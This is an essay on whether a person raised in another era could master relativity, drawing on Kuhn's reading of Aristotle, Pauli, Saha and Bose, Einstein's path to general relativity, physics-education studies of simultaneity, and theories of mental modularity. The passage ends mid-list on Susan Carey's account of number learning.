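### Kuhn learns to read him

In the summer of 1947, Thomas Kuhn, later famous for his theory of scientific revolutions, was a physics doctoral student at Harvard preparing lectures on the origins of seventeenth-century mechanics. *What Did Aristotle Teach Kuhn?* draws on his own accounts of what happened. He read Aristotle's *Physics* to find out how much mechanics Aristotle had known and how much he had left for Galileo and Newton to discover. Aristotle seemed to have known almost none, and to have been wrong about most of the subject. This puzzled Kuhn, because scholars had taken the book seriously for centuries. Then,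 as he looked out of the window, what he had read suddenly made sense, and Aristotle seemed to him "a very good physicist indeed", though of a kind he had never imagined.

Kuhn had noticed that Aristotle's subject was change in general rather than mechanics, so a stone's fall and a child's growth to adulthood belonged to the same study. Newton treated motion at a steady speed as a state that continues until something interferes, whereas Aristotle treated motion as a change from one state to another, and a body's position as one of its qualities, much like its colour or warmth. Such a change has a beginning and an end, and it makes sense to ask what it is for. Many of the apparent absurdities in the book follow from this view. Kuhn later advised students to look for such absurdities first and to ask how a sensible person could have written them.

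Kuhn and Rovelli agree that Aristotle's physics is coherent, but they disagree about how it relates to ours. Rovelli thinks that Galileo built on Aristotle and that traces of the old theory survive in modern physics, such as the distinction between how a body moves when left alone and how it moves under a force. Kuhn thought that the old physics formed a whole, which people had to break up before they could arrive at Newton's.

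If Kuhn is right, the adult Aristotle would find relativity harder to learn than his intelligence would suggest. He would first have to stop asking his own questions, as Kuhn had to stop asking Newton's to understand Aristotle. Kuhn managed this in his twenties, from a book, and reported that he had learned to some extent to think like an Aristotelian. This is one man's account, which he first published at length thirty years later, and he was moving from a harder physics to one with almost no mathematics. It is still some evidence that a trained adult can learn a way of thinking foreign to his own.

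### A physicist born in 1900

We can compare an Aristotle raised from infancy in 1900 with people born around that year. Wolfgang Pauli was fifteen when Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915. In September 1918, before he had attended any university lectures as a student, Pauli submitted a paper on the energy of the gravitational field in the new theory.

Straumann (2008) writes in *Wolfgang Pauli and Modern Physics* that Pauli then went to Munich to study with Arnold Sommerfeld, and at nineteen wrote two papers on the mathematician Hermann Weyl's attempt to unify gravity with electromagnetism. In one, he worked out what a version of Weyl's theory implied for the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight. Weyl wrote to him in May 1919 that he could hardly conceive how anyone so young had acquired the necessary knowledge and freedom of thought. Sommerfeld then assigned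 him the chapter on relativity for an encyclopaedia of the mathematical sciences. According to *On Wolfgang Pauli's most important contributions to physics*, Pauli started in the summer of 1920 and delivered the manuscript early in 1921. It ran to 237 printed pages and covered almost 400 publications.

By any reasonable standard, Pauli had mastered relativity before he was twenty-one and was not merely repeating known results from memory. *Lorentz, Poincare, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity* (2025) lists the topics of his survey, which range from simultaneity and the addition of velocities to the mathematical foundations of general relativity. Einstein praised the sureness of its deductions and criticism.

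But Pauli, born in 1900, was an unusual child. His father was a professor of chemistry in Vienna, and his godfather was the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach, whose criticism of Newton's absolute space had influenced Einstein. While still at school, Pauli knew the mathematics and physics of his day. In 1921 Sommerfeld told the physicist Lise Meitner that Pauli could learn nothing more from him and was only completing the six semesters the law required for a doctorate.

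Pauli's case therefore shows how far someone born in 1900 could get, and how early, under excellent conditions, but it provides very little evidence of how much those conditions contributed. The cases of people who learned relativity in places where modern physics was new help answer that question.

### Calcutta, Japan and China

Meghnad Saha and Satyendra Nath Bose were born in Bengal in 1893 and 1894. Saha's father kept a small shop in a village. They were classmates at Presidency College in Calcutta, where Bose came first in the examinations and Saha second, and both took a master's degree in 1915. Calcutta University set up a physics department in 1916 and soon hired them. According to *How the Saha Ionization Equation Was Discovered* (2018), the university assigned Saha to teach quantum theory and Bose to teach relativity.

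In 1920 the university published their translation of papers by Einstein and by Hermann Minkowski, who had recast special relativity as a geometry of spacetime. The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis wrote a historical introduction. *Albert Einstein*, an account of the physicist's work in 1905, describes the volume as the first English translation of these papers. It let English-speaking students read some of the founding papers of relativity. The two translators were lecturers in their twenties, and the university's physics department was four years old.

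*Satyendra Nath Bose* (2022) describes both men as "entirely self-taught in Physics", which is misleading unless it means modern physics. Their degrees were in mixed mathematics, which included a good deal of mechanics, and their college's staff included Jagadish Chandra Bose, an experimental physicist who had worked with radio waves in the 1890s. They had to teach themselves relativity and quantum theory because nobody in Calcutta could teach them, but they had the mathematics to do it. *The Interaction of Matter and Radiation* (2024) stresses that Bengal was poor, under colonial rule and without much tradition of research in modern physics, but Bengal did have a European-style university, founded in 1857.

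Saha and Bose also contributed to the new physics. In 1920 Saha found an equation for how hot a gas must be before its atoms lose electrons, which let astronomers work out the temperatures of stars from their light. In 1924, about eight years after preparing his first lectures on the new physics, Bose found a new derivation of Planck's law of radiation that Einstein had missed. After a journal rejected the paper, Bose sent it to Einstein, who translated it into German and had it published.

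Japan had a longer start, since the University of Tokyo opened in 1877 and a generation of Japanese physicists had trained there and in Germany before Einstein published anything. Jun Ishiwara, born in 1881, published on relativity in 1909 and then spent two years in Europe, where he worked with Sommerfeld and Einstein. He interpreted for Einstein during Einstein's lecture tour of Japan in November and December 1922. Many of the people who packed the halls to see a celebrity surely understood little, but the physicists in the audience had been working on the theory for years.

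Relativity reached China through several intermediaries. Hu's *U.S. Scientists and the Chinese Reception of Relativity* identifies Li Fangbai as the first Chinese physicist to introduce the theory. Li, born in 1890, had studied in Japan and relied entirely on Western works, especially those of the American scientists Gilbert Lewis and Richard Tolman. Two leading Chinese theorists who worked on general relativity in the 1930s and 1940s had degrees from Caltech and MIT. The publisher's description of Hu's *China and Albert Einstein* (2005) traces the preparation back to Jesuit missionaries in the seventeenth century and Western educators in the nineteenth. Still, the Chinese state examined its future officials on the Confucian classics until 1905, the year of special relativity, and the country's idea of an education changed very abruptly in the following decades.

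These cases count against the idea that people can learn modern physics only if their family or nation has lived with it for many generations. Saha's grandparents, like Aristotle's, had no use for Newton's physics. The cases don't show that someone can learn relativity without preparation, because all of these physicists had studied mathematics and classical physics first. That preparation took about fifteen years of one person's life, and an infant adopted in 1900 would have had the same time.

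### Einstein's eight years

Discovering general relativity took longer than learning it. According to Ishiwara's notes on Einstein's Kyoto lecture, it occurred to Einstein in 1907, at the patent office in Bern, that a man in free fall does not feel his own weight. This led him to link gravity with acceleration. He published the idea that year, then needed eight years to turn it into a theory.

By 1912 Einstein had an equation for gravity in the simplest case, where nothing moves or changes. He had realised that a full theory would need ten quantities at each point of spacetime, where Newton had needed one. He did not know how to handle them, so when he moved back to Zurich that summer, he asked Marcel Grossmann for help.

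Grossmann was an old friend of Einstein's who had entered the Zurich polytechnic with him in 1896, in a section with only eleven new students. Sauer (2013), in *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity*, reports from the archives that Grossmann averaged 5.23 out of 6 in the final examinations and Einstein 4.91. Einstein had prepared for his examinations from Grossmann's lecture notes, and in 1902 Grossmann's father helped him get his job at the patent office. Sauer calls the story that Einstein missed most of his lectures an urban legend, though Weinstein (2023), in *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?*, repeats that he habitually skipped mathematics lectures. The polytechnic required regular attendance and reprimanded some of his classmates for their absences. Einstein had a good mathematical education, but it did not include the mathematics he needed.

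Grossmann found it in the work of the Italian mathematicians Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita, who had published a comprehensive account in 1901. Einstein later recalled mainly that Grossmann had shown him the literature, which Sauer thinks gives Grossmann too little credit. Grossmann recognised what kind of mathematical object the ten quantities were, extended the Italians' methods, and wrote a new exposition of them. In the notebook Einstein kept that winter, Grossmann's name appears beside the Riemann tensor, the expression for curvature from which one can build the equations of general relativity.

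In the notebook, Einstein wrote down the form that those equations take when gravity is weak, but then dropped it. As Weinstein explains, the equations conflicted with his mistaken assumption that space stays flat around a weak source at rest. Straumann (2011) writes in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity* that Einstein narrowly missed the final theory and lost about three years.

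In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published a different theory, which historians call the *Entwurf* ("outline") theory after the paper's German title. Its equations for gravity kept their form only in certain coordinate systems. Einstein had hoped for equations that would hold in all of them, but he convinced himself, through an ingenious but mistaken argument, that no acceptable theory could have such equations. He and his friend Michele Besso calculated what the theory implied for Mercury. The long axis of Mercury's orbit turns slowly, and Newton's theory left 43 seconds of arc per century of that turning unexplained, while the *Entwurf* theory yielded 18.

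Einstein still defended the theory for more than two years. In the autumn of 1915 he found that it also failed for rotating systems, gave it up, and went back to an expression that Grossmann had shown him three years earlier. That November he presented a paper to the Prussian Academy each week for four weeks. In the third he explained Mercury's 43 seconds. *Einstein's Working Sheets and His Search For a Unified Field Theory* (2019) mentions that historians used to wonder how he could do that calculation within days of changing his equations. He could do it because he and Besso had already worked out the method for the wrong theory. The fourth paper, on 25 November, contained the final equations.

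Weinstein concludes that Grossmann and Besso contributed a great deal but that the framework was mainly Einstein's. That seems fair, since Grossmann had the mathematics but showed no sign of wanting a theory of gravity. A person can be able to learn a theory and still have almost no chance of discovering it. When Einstein first wrote down something like the right equations, they helped him little because he misjudged what they ought to look like. Pauli, who could start from the finished theory, submitted his first paper on it less than three years after Einstein had completed it.

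### Would somebody else have found it?

If Einstein had died in childhood, physicists might have found relativity anyway. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the American sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) collected 148 inventions and discoveries that different people had made independently at about the same time. For example, Newton and Leibniz developed the calculus, and Darwin and Wallace arrived at natural selection. Kelly (2010), a writer on technology, quotes their example of the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented. Ogburn and Thomas suggest that it was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

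The sociologist Robert Merton developed the idea in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He argued that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators work on the problem. Merton still saw a role for genius. In a 1961 paper, he pointed out that Lord Kelvin had taken part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, shared with some thirty other scientists. None of these discoveries depended on Kelvin, but it took all those other scientists, some of them eminent, to make the discoveries he made by himself. On this view, a genius is someone who makes many discoveries that other people would have made separately, and often later.

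But a list of multiples can't show how common they are, because nobody lists the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* looks for studies that come closer to a census. In a survey of 1,947 scientists in 1966, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If the scientists were on average halfway through their projects, about 2.5 per cent of projects would eventually be scooped. In structural biology, where almost every team deposits its results in a shared database before publication, a later study found that 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.

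Clancy then asks how long a discovery would be delayed if its discoverer dropped it. If the chance that somebody else publishes it in any given year is p, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is (1 − p)²⁰. For p = 3 per cent this is 54 per cent, so an average result would more likely than not stay undiscovered for two decades. But important problems attract more people. For p = 10 per cent, a figure Clancy uses for illustration, the chance of a twenty-year gap is only 12 per cent. The calculation assumes that p is constant, which is doubtful, since a problem may get easier as related knowledge grows.

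Special and general relativity probably belong at different ends of this range. Hendrik Lorentz published the equations that convert one observer's measurements into another's in 1904, and by the summer of 1905 Henri Poincaré had corrected them and stated the principle of relativity. Neither drew Einstein's conclusion about time in the way he did, but they were close, and Einstein wrote in 1955 that the special theory had been ripe for discovery. General relativity is a theory of gravity, and few people were looking for a new one. Fewer still thought gravity had anything to do with acceleration. The mathematician David Hilbert submitted a paper with similar equations in November 1915, five days before Einstein's last one. But he had heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory that summer, so his work was not independent, and he seems to have revised the paper after Einstein's appeared.

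An Aristotle born in 1879 would thus have had a fair chance of contributing to special relativity if he had become a physicist in the right circle, but a very poor chance of arriving at general relativity by 1915. Almost every physicist of the time also had a poor chance of doing that, so his probable failure would be almost no evidence about what he could learn.

### The failures that nobody recorded

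All of this evidence comes from successes. Historians write about Pauli and not about the students who sat near him in Munich and gave up on tensors. We know about Bose's and Saha's early studies mainly because of what they later discovered. One genuine case is still enough to show that someone born around 1900 could master relativity, or that someone could do so without several generations of physicists behind him. But famous cases are almost useless for the claim about a thousand Athenian infants and a thousand infants of 1900, because testing it requires knowing how many people tried.

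The selection of problems is harder to correct. Since a list of achievements can't reveal domains that are closed to us, one would like to add a list of failures. Part of that list exists. Astronomers knew from 1859 that something was wrong with Mercury's orbit, and for the next 56 years a careful historian could have entered it as a problem that nobody could solve. But to get onto such a list a problem has to be one that people can state. In 1850 no physicist counted it among the unsolved problems that two observers might disagree about which events are simultaneous. Physicists had missed it without noticing, and by the time it was generally recognised as a problem it was nearly solved. We know of unnoticed failures like this only when they have come to an end, so our count of them leaves out any that are permanent. (LeCun makes a similar point when he says that people overlook their own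 blind spots.)

Sometimes one group of people discovers what another has missed. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians worked partly in isolation from each other. Clancy quotes the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might be able to help. When the barriers came down, he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. Diaconis had known he was stuck, but the Americans did not know what they were missing until they could compare their work with that of another community. Because that community was also human, the comparison could reveal only gaps that humans are able to fill.

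## How do people learn physics that contradicts their intuition?

Historians write about the people who mastered relativity, but physics teachers also see students who fail to learn it. Since around 1980, researchers have tested thousands of ordinary students' understanding of physics before and after a course. In special relativity, the main obstacle seems conceptual rather than mathematical, because the theory's best-known result, that moving clocks run slow, takes only a few lines to derive.

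### A clock made of light

A light clock has two mirrors, one above the other, and a flash of light that bounces between them. Suppose the mirrors are 4 feet apart and the clock is on a train moving at 0.6 times the speed of light. Light travels about a foot in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second).

1. For a passenger, the clock is at rest. The light goes straight up, covers 4 feet and takes 4 nanoseconds.
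2. For a pedestrian beside the track, the upper mirror moves along while the light is on its way. The light therefore follows a slanting path, which is longer than 4 feet.
3. Light has the same speed for both of them, so the longer path takes more time. Call this time t, in nanoseconds. During it the light covers t feet and the train covers 0.6t feet.
4. The slanting path is the long side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 4 and 0.6t. By Pythagoras, t² = 4² + (0.6t)².
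5. So 0.64t² = 16, t² = 25 and t = 5.

The same process takes 4 nanoseconds for the passenger and 5 for the pedestrian, so the factor is 5/4, or 1.25. Repeating the steps with letters instead of numbers gives the general formula for γ.

Step 4 assumes that both people measure the same height for the clock. If motion made things shorter in height, the pedestrian would find that the moving train fits under a low bridge, while the passenger would find that the moving bridge is too low and the train hits it. Both can't happen, so the two heights must be the same.

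Mechanical clocks slow down as well as light clocks, though one might suspect that only light clocks do. *Einstein's Cat* (2025) shows this by putting a light clock, a mechanical clock and a cat on board, with a device that kills the cat if the clocks fall out of step. For the passenger, both clocks are at rest and agree, so the cat lives. The pedestrian must also find the cat alive, so the mechanical clock must slow down by the same factor as the light clock.

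A schoolchild of 1914 could have followed all of this, but it leads to a puzzle. The passenger can make the same argument about a light clock beside the track, since from her point of view the track is moving. She and the pedestrian each conclude that the other's clocks run slow.

### Why both of them can be right

Comparing a moving clock with clocks on the track requires two track clocks in different places. Suppose the train's clock and track clock A both show zero as the train passes A. When the train reaches track clock B, the train's clock shows 10 hours and B shows 12.5. The pedestrian says that the train's clock has lost 2.5 hours.

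The passenger accepts all these readings. But she says that the track clocks run slow, so B advanced by only 8 hours during her ten (10 divided by 1.25), and that it shows 12.5 because it was already 4.5 hours ahead when she passed A. The pedestrian replies that B showed zero at that moment. They disagree about what B showed when the train passed A, and this disagreement is the relativity of simultaneity. The 4.5 hours come from the term vx/c² in the formula for converting times. Since B is 7.5 light-hours from A, the term is 0.6 times 7.5, or 4.5.

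Einstein argued for this conclusion with a story about lightning. Two bolts strike the ends of a moving train and leave scorch marks on the ground. The pedestrian is standing halfway between the marks, and both flashes reach him together. They travelled equal distances at equal speed, so he concludes that the bolts struck simultaneously. The passenger, sitting in the middle of the train, is moving towards the front flash and away from the rear one, so the front flash reaches her first. Everybody has to agree on that, because both flashes arrive at the same place, her seat. But for her, too, the flashes travelled equal distances at equal speed, so she concludes that the front bolt struck first.

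The passenger and the pedestrian disagree even after each has allowed for the time the light took to arrive. Their disagreement is easy to confuse with an effect that would also occur in Newton's physics. Because light takes time to reach us, two people in different places may see the same pair of events in a different order.

### Curved tubes and thrown coins

People also misunderstand kinds of motion that physicists explained in the seventeenth century. Around 1980, the psychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues at Johns Hopkins University showed students drawings of curved tubes lying flat and asked them to draw the path a ball would take after leaving each tube. The ball goes straight, since nothing pushes it sideways once it is out. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics*, 33 per cent drew a curved path for a tube shaped like a C, and 51 per cent did so for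 a spiral tube. In interviews, some said the tube gives the ball a curving momentum that gradually wears off.

In *Naive Theories of Motion*, McCloskey (1983) concluded that people acquire a well-developed theory of motion from experience, and that it resembles a theory held before Newton, in which a moving body is kept going by a force inside it. Medieval scholars called this supposed force impetus. Aristotle himself thought that the air keeps a thrown stone going. The belief in impetus affects how people act as well as how they draw the paths of moving objects. McCloskey and a colleague asked people to push a puck through a channel curved so slightly that a straight push would have worked, and a quarter showed signs of expecting the puck to keep curving.

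The belief doesn't seem to be inborn. In *Development of intuitive theories of motion* (1986), Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt gave the tube problem to college students and to children aged four to twelve. The preschoolers did as well as the college students, but the schoolchildren did worse than both.

It may also be less stubborn than the early studies suggested. People make far fewer of these mistakes when they watch realistic motion than when they look at sketches. For *Impetus-Force-Like Drawings May Be Less Common Than You Think* (2022), Robertson, Goodhew and Heron gave slightly altered versions of three old questions to students at six American universities who had already studied forces. On each question, fewer students gave impetus-like answers than in the original study. When a high-school sample was asked in 1990 which forces act on a swinging pendulum, 63 per cent drew a force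 in the direction of motion, although no such force exists. In the new sample, 14.5 per cent drew a horizontal arrow of any kind, with a range from under 5 per cent in one course to 37 per cent in another. Robertson and colleagues don't know why the figures fell, but better teaching is a plausible reason, since all the courses drew on research about how students learn physics.

There is stronger evidence that teaching matters. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected results from 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students, who took a multiple-choice test of the basic concepts of mechanics before and after the course. He measured each course by its normalised gain,

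g = (final average − initial average) / (100 − initial average),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the class achieved. A class that rises from 44 to 57 per cent has gained 13 points out of a possible 56, so g is 0.23. That was the average for the 14 courses that relied on lectures, set-piece experiments and routine problems. The 48 courses in which students regularly worked through questions with one another and got immediate feedback averaged 0.48, enough to take the same class from 44 to 71.

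Hake relied on teachers to send him their results, and he acknowledges that those with good results were more likely to do so. Teachers who try new methods may also be more enthusiastic than those who don't. Even so, all 14 traditional courses had gains below 0.3, and none of the 62 courses reached 0.7. An ordinary lecture course closed less than a quarter of the gap, even in Newton's mechanics, where students can at least watch the objects they study. A student who leaves such a course with the wrong ideas is therefore poor evidence that they couldn't have learned the right ones.

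### Two volcanoes and a spacecraft

The best evidence on relativity comes from *Student understanding of time in special relativity*, for which Scherr, Shaffer and Vokos tested about 800 students over five years at the University of Washington and two other universities. In their main question, Mount Rainier and Mount Hood, 300 kilometres apart, erupt at the same time for an observer on the ground. A spacecraft flying from Rainier towards Hood at 0.8 of the speed of light is directly over Rainier when Rainier erupts. Students had to say which volcano erupts first in the spacecraft's frame of reference, meaning for observers moving with it.

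The answer is Hood, for the same reason that the front bolt strikes first for the passenger. At this speed γ is 5/3, and by the formula Hood erupts about 1.3 thousandths of a second earlier. Most students said Rainier, because the pilot is right above it and sees it erupt first. They confused when an eruption happens with when the pilot sees it.

To test whether the wording caused the errors, the researchers rewrote the question several times. In the most explicit version, they stated that all observers correct for the travel time of light. They put this version on the exam that physics graduate students had to pass to become doctoral candidates, and 7 of the 23 students got it right. Interviews with other students helped explain the errors. Several said the pilot would see Rainier erupt first but, after correcting for the light's travel time, would conclude that the eruptions were simultaneous.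 They had heard in lectures that simultaneity is relative, but thought this referred to delays in seeing events. So they could agree with the lecturer and still believe that there is a single true time order for everyone. Some read the term vx/c² as a correction for the travel time of light.

Part of the difficulty arises even without relativity. The researchers also asked about an assistant at the foot of Mount Rainier, at rest relative to the first observer. The eruptions are simultaneous for her too, as they would be in Newton's physics. After ordinary teaching, only about 30 per cent of introductory students and 40 per cent of advanced undergraduates answered correctly. Most of the others thought that each observer has their own frame of reference, made up of what they see.

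*The challenge of changing deeply-held student beliefs about the relativity of simultaneity*, a follow-up by Scherr, Shaffer and Vokos, describes an attempt to teach the idea better through two tutorials, which took students about two hours in small groups. The students worked through a version of the lightning story in which the passenger has a tape player that starts when the front flash reaches it and stops when the rear flash does. If both arrive together, it stays silent. Most students worked out that in the pedestrian's frame the flashes reach the passenger at different times, so the tape plays. They then said that in the passenger's own frame the flashes arrive together, so the tape doesn't play.

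The students began to argue when they were asked whether the tape would have moved when she took it out. Many decided that it had played for one person and not for the other ("That's one awesome tape player", as a high-school student put it). They preferred this contradiction to giving up the assumption that the two bolts struck at the same time for everybody, which very few considered. Aristotle had been in a similar position when he reasoned correctly about how bodies would fall in a void, and then rejected the possibility of a void. But the students generally changed their minds after going over the steps several times, and some could no longer remember why they had found it hard.

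The table gives the percentage who answered the volcano question correctly, rounded to the nearest 5, from the two papers by Scherr and colleagues.

| Students | Before teaching | After ordinary teaching | After the tutorials as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introductory honours course | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Advanced undergraduates | 15 | 25 | 55 |
| Doctoral examination | – | 30 | – |

The percentages in each row come from different classes, and the doctoral students answered the more explicit version. The same team wrote the tutorials and the test. Still, two hours of well-designed work apparently helped first-year students more than years of physics had helped graduates. Almost half of the honours students still failed, and they had strong backgrounds in science and mathematics, so the figures are weak evidence about people in general.

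### Curved space for eight-year-olds

Some physicists think that schools make relativity harder by teaching Newton first. Einstein-First, a project begun at the University of Western Australia, therefore introduces Einstein's ideas in primary school. *Can 8-Year-Olds Understand Concepts of Einsteinian Physics?* (Kaur, Banavathu and colleagues, 2022) describes nine one-hour lessons for 60 children aged seven and eight. The children drew triangles on woks and found that the angles add up to a different total than on flat paper. They also sent toy cars along parallel paths on a stretched sheet with a weight in the middle, and watched the paths cross.

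In one of the two classes, the regular teacher joined in and the children had extra revision. On video, these children could answer questions about the new concepts. The other class had relief teachers, and its questionnaire results were markedly different. The team attributed this to the teachers' involvement, but also found that questionnaires work badly at this age. The team answers the question in its title with a conditional yes. *Developing and implementing an Einsteinian science curriculum from Years 3 to 10* (Kaur, Kersting and colleagues, 2023) reports a later, larger trial with 315 students at six schools and describes the results as generally positive.

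Other projects have found more exactly where the children's understanding stops. In *Physics for the masses* (2021), primary-school pupils still knew a month later what happens to parallel lines and triangles on a curved surface. Most now described gravity as a kind of deformation, but only a few saw it as a property of spacetime. In *Einsteinian gravitational concepts throughout secondary school* (2023), 183 English pupils had a single session with the stretched sheet. They could appreciate the effects of curvature, and the older ones did better, but a deeper understanding would have taken more sessions.

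More recent work is aimed at older students. *Einstein's elevator and the principle of equivalence* (2025) describes a working version of Einstein's lift that researchers built for Italian students in their last two years of school. The researchers believed these students could understand the guiding ideas of general relativity without its mathematics. *Teaching special relativity in elementary physics or upper high school courses* (2025) proposes lessons that start by asking what a clock is and only then turn to time dilation and simultaneity, which seems the right order given the volcano results.

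Young children can learn that mass curves space without finding the idea upsetting. But the nine lessons in Perth included nothing on simultaneity. The stretched sheet is also a limited guide, because marbles roll towards the dip only if ordinary gravity pulls them down. The sheet represents curved space, whereas gravity on Earth, as Kaur and colleagues explain, comes mostly from the stretching of time. If these children did much better than others on the volcano question at eighteen, the usual mistakes would come from Newtonian lessons. But I suspect people learn absolute simultaneity from everyday life, without any help from schools.

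### How much of this is mastery?

People who learn a scientific idea properly may still have the intuition it contradicts. In 2012 the psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel had college students judge, as fast as they could, whether statements were true or false. Some statements, such as "The Moon goes round the Earth", agreed with both science and childhood intuition. Others, such as "The Earth goes round the Sun", were true but went against intuition. Across ten fields, the students were slower and less accurate when science and intuition disagreed.

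*How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding* describes mistakes that look like the old beliefs. These are stronger evidence than slower answers, which might only mean that the statements were less familiar. Under time pressure, undergraduates tend to classify moving but nonliving things as alive, as preschoolers do. People with Alzheimer's disease make the same mistake even without time pressure, and define life by motion. Shtulman and Valcarcel's ten fields did not include relativity, but it would be surprising if the sense of a universal "now" were easier to lose than these beliefs.

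People can know relativity at several levels. They may be able to state its claims, calculate with its formulas, reason with it about new situations, or even find it natural, but reaching one level doesn't guarantee reaching the next. Scherr and colleagues report that after ordinary teaching most students can state that light has the same speed in every frame, but few can use this to analyse a situation. They also asked students to find the speed at which an observer would count two explosions as simultaneous. About 45 per cent of introductory students solved this after ordinary teaching, compared with 10 per cent for a problem about volcanoes. In the volcano problem, a formula was less help to students who had misunderstood what "the time of an event" means.

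Reasoning about new situations still seems the right standard for mastery, since the explosions problem suggests that students can use the formulas without knowing what the symbols stand for. The standard is demanding, and most of the 23 graduate students didn't meet it on this topic, although they were training to be physicists and could presumably do much else with the theory. Someone can master the theory and still feel the old intuition, just as people who have measured the two lines in an optical illusion know they are equal but still see one as longer.

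By this standard, far fewer people master relativity than take courses in it, but they don't all need Pauli's talent. About half a class of good first-year students could reason correctly about the volcanoes after two extra hours. An Aristotle raised from infancy in 1900 would have started with the same false belief about simultaneity as his classmates and would have had to reason his way past it as they did.

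## Is there one general ability to learn, or many special ones?

Someone can accept that simultaneity is relative and still feel that there is one universal "now". The part of the mind that accepts the theory apparently doesn't change the part that produces the feeling. Psychologists disagree about how many such parts there are and whether any is a general-purpose learner. If none is, it is puzzling that anyone can learn relativity.

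### Fodor's sealed systems

The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed the best-known division in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), which separates the broad claim that the mind contains many different mechanisms from the narrower claim that some of them are modules. A module deals with one kind of input, works fast and automatically, and can't use information from the rest of the mind. This last property matters most to Fodor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) illustrates it with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines still look unequal after you have measured them.

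Fodor thought that perception and language consist of modules, which are sealed off from most of what a person knows. But he argued that the central systems, which decide what to believe, can't be sealed off this way, for two reasons. Anything a person knows might turn out to bear on anything else, as the orbit of Mercury turned out to bear on the geometry of space. People also judge a hypothesis partly by how well it fits everything else they believe.

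This argument treats individual thought as a small-scale version of science, which is questionable. Physicists needed decades to connect Mercury's orbit with geometry, while a person deciding whether to take an umbrella considers far less information. Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument only requires ordinary thinking to be fairly open to outside information, which is hard to deny. The claim about perception is less secure. Hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari are nearly immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion, so upbringing seems to affect even how lines look. A brain area that researchers once thought was only for recognising faces also responds to cars and birds.

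If Fodor is right, Aristotle would have learned relativity with his central system. That explains very little, because Fodor had no theory of how a central system works and doubted that anyone would find one. (He also took seriously the possibility that some thoughts are beyond us.)

### Massive modularity and the four cards

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby went further in 1992, arguing that the whole mind is modular. Our ancestors had to find food, choose mates and avoid predators, and a specialised mechanism solves its own problem faster and more reliably than a general one. Natural selection should therefore have produced a mind with many specialised mechanisms, like the tools in a Swiss Army knife. Defenders of this view use "module" more loosely than Fodor did, to mean any mechanism with a specialised function, whether or not it is sealed off from the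 rest of the mind.

The philosopher Richard Samuels objected that a few general mechanisms with access to a library of specialised programs might do just as well. The difference matters for Aristotle because new programs can be added to such a library.

Cosmides and Tooby's best-known evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side? Most people choose A alone, or A and 4. About one student in ten gives the right answer, which is A and 7, because only a card with a vowel and an odd number would break the rule.

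In another version of the task, the cards stand for people in a bar where anyone who drinks beer must be over 19. The cards show "beer", "cola", "22" and "16". In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox found that almost three-quarters of a group of Florida students correctly chose "beer" and "16".

The students already knew this rule, so in 1989 Cosmides tried unfamiliar ones. In one story, a tribe lets a man eat cassava root, a prized food, only if he has a tattoo. About three-quarters of her participants solved this puzzle, compared with about a fifth when a similar rule described local habits. She concluded that people have a mechanism for detecting cheaters, who take a benefit without meeting its conditions.

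Other psychologists explained the results differently. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had already shown in 1985 that about 60 per cent of people solve the puzzle when it uses a bare rule of permission ("If one is to take action A, then one must first satisfy precondition P"), which doesn't mention cheating. They thought people learn general schemas for permission and obligation. People also do well with safety rules, such as wearing gloves to clean up blood. Cosmides and Tooby attribute this to a separate mechanism for hazards. With colleagues, they found a brain-damaged patient who reasoned normally about precautions but poorly about exchanges, which is interesting evidence but comes from only one patient. Fodor pointed out that the two puzzles are different tasks, since people in the bar puzzle look for who is breaking the rule and don't ask whether it is true.

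The experiments show that people reason much better about some subjects than others, but they are weak evidence for an inherited cheater detector. Even if people do have one, it would not prevent Aristotle from mastering relativity, because people can also reason correctly about subjects for which nobody has proposed a special module. Wason, for example, knew the answer to his own puzzle about vowels and even numbers.

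Relativity is a harder case for massive modularity, because no ancestor needed a mechanism for it. The anthropologist Dan Sperber replies that a mechanism responds to any input that fits it, whatever it evolved for. Face recognition responds to masks and portraits, and people make them partly for that reason. This explains portraits well, but to explain how people understand the equations of general relativity, one would have to say which mechanisms respond to them and how those mechanisms work together.

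### What babies start with

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke studies babies to find what human learning starts from, using the fact that they look longer at things that surprise them. *Big Answers from Little People*, a 2005 profile of her in Scientific American, reports that babies expect a moving object to keep moving at four months, but don't expect its path to be smooth until about eight months. At six months they can tell 8 discs from 16 and 16 from 32, but not 8 from 12 or 16 from 24. They seem to respond to the ratio between two amounts, and to need a ratio close to two to one.

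Spelke infers that humans are born with systems for objects, persons, space and number, which she calls core knowledge. A baby's systems resemble those of an adult rhesus monkey. The theory is controversial, partly because it is hard to tell why a baby stares at a display for a long time. The display may violate an expectation or just look different from the last one.

None of these systems can represent exactly seven, let alone minus seven. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), the psychologist Susan Carey explains how children get from core knowledge to exact numbers.

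1. A two-year-old learns to recite "one, two, three, four" as she might a nursery rhyme. If you ask her for three toy fish, she grabs a handful.
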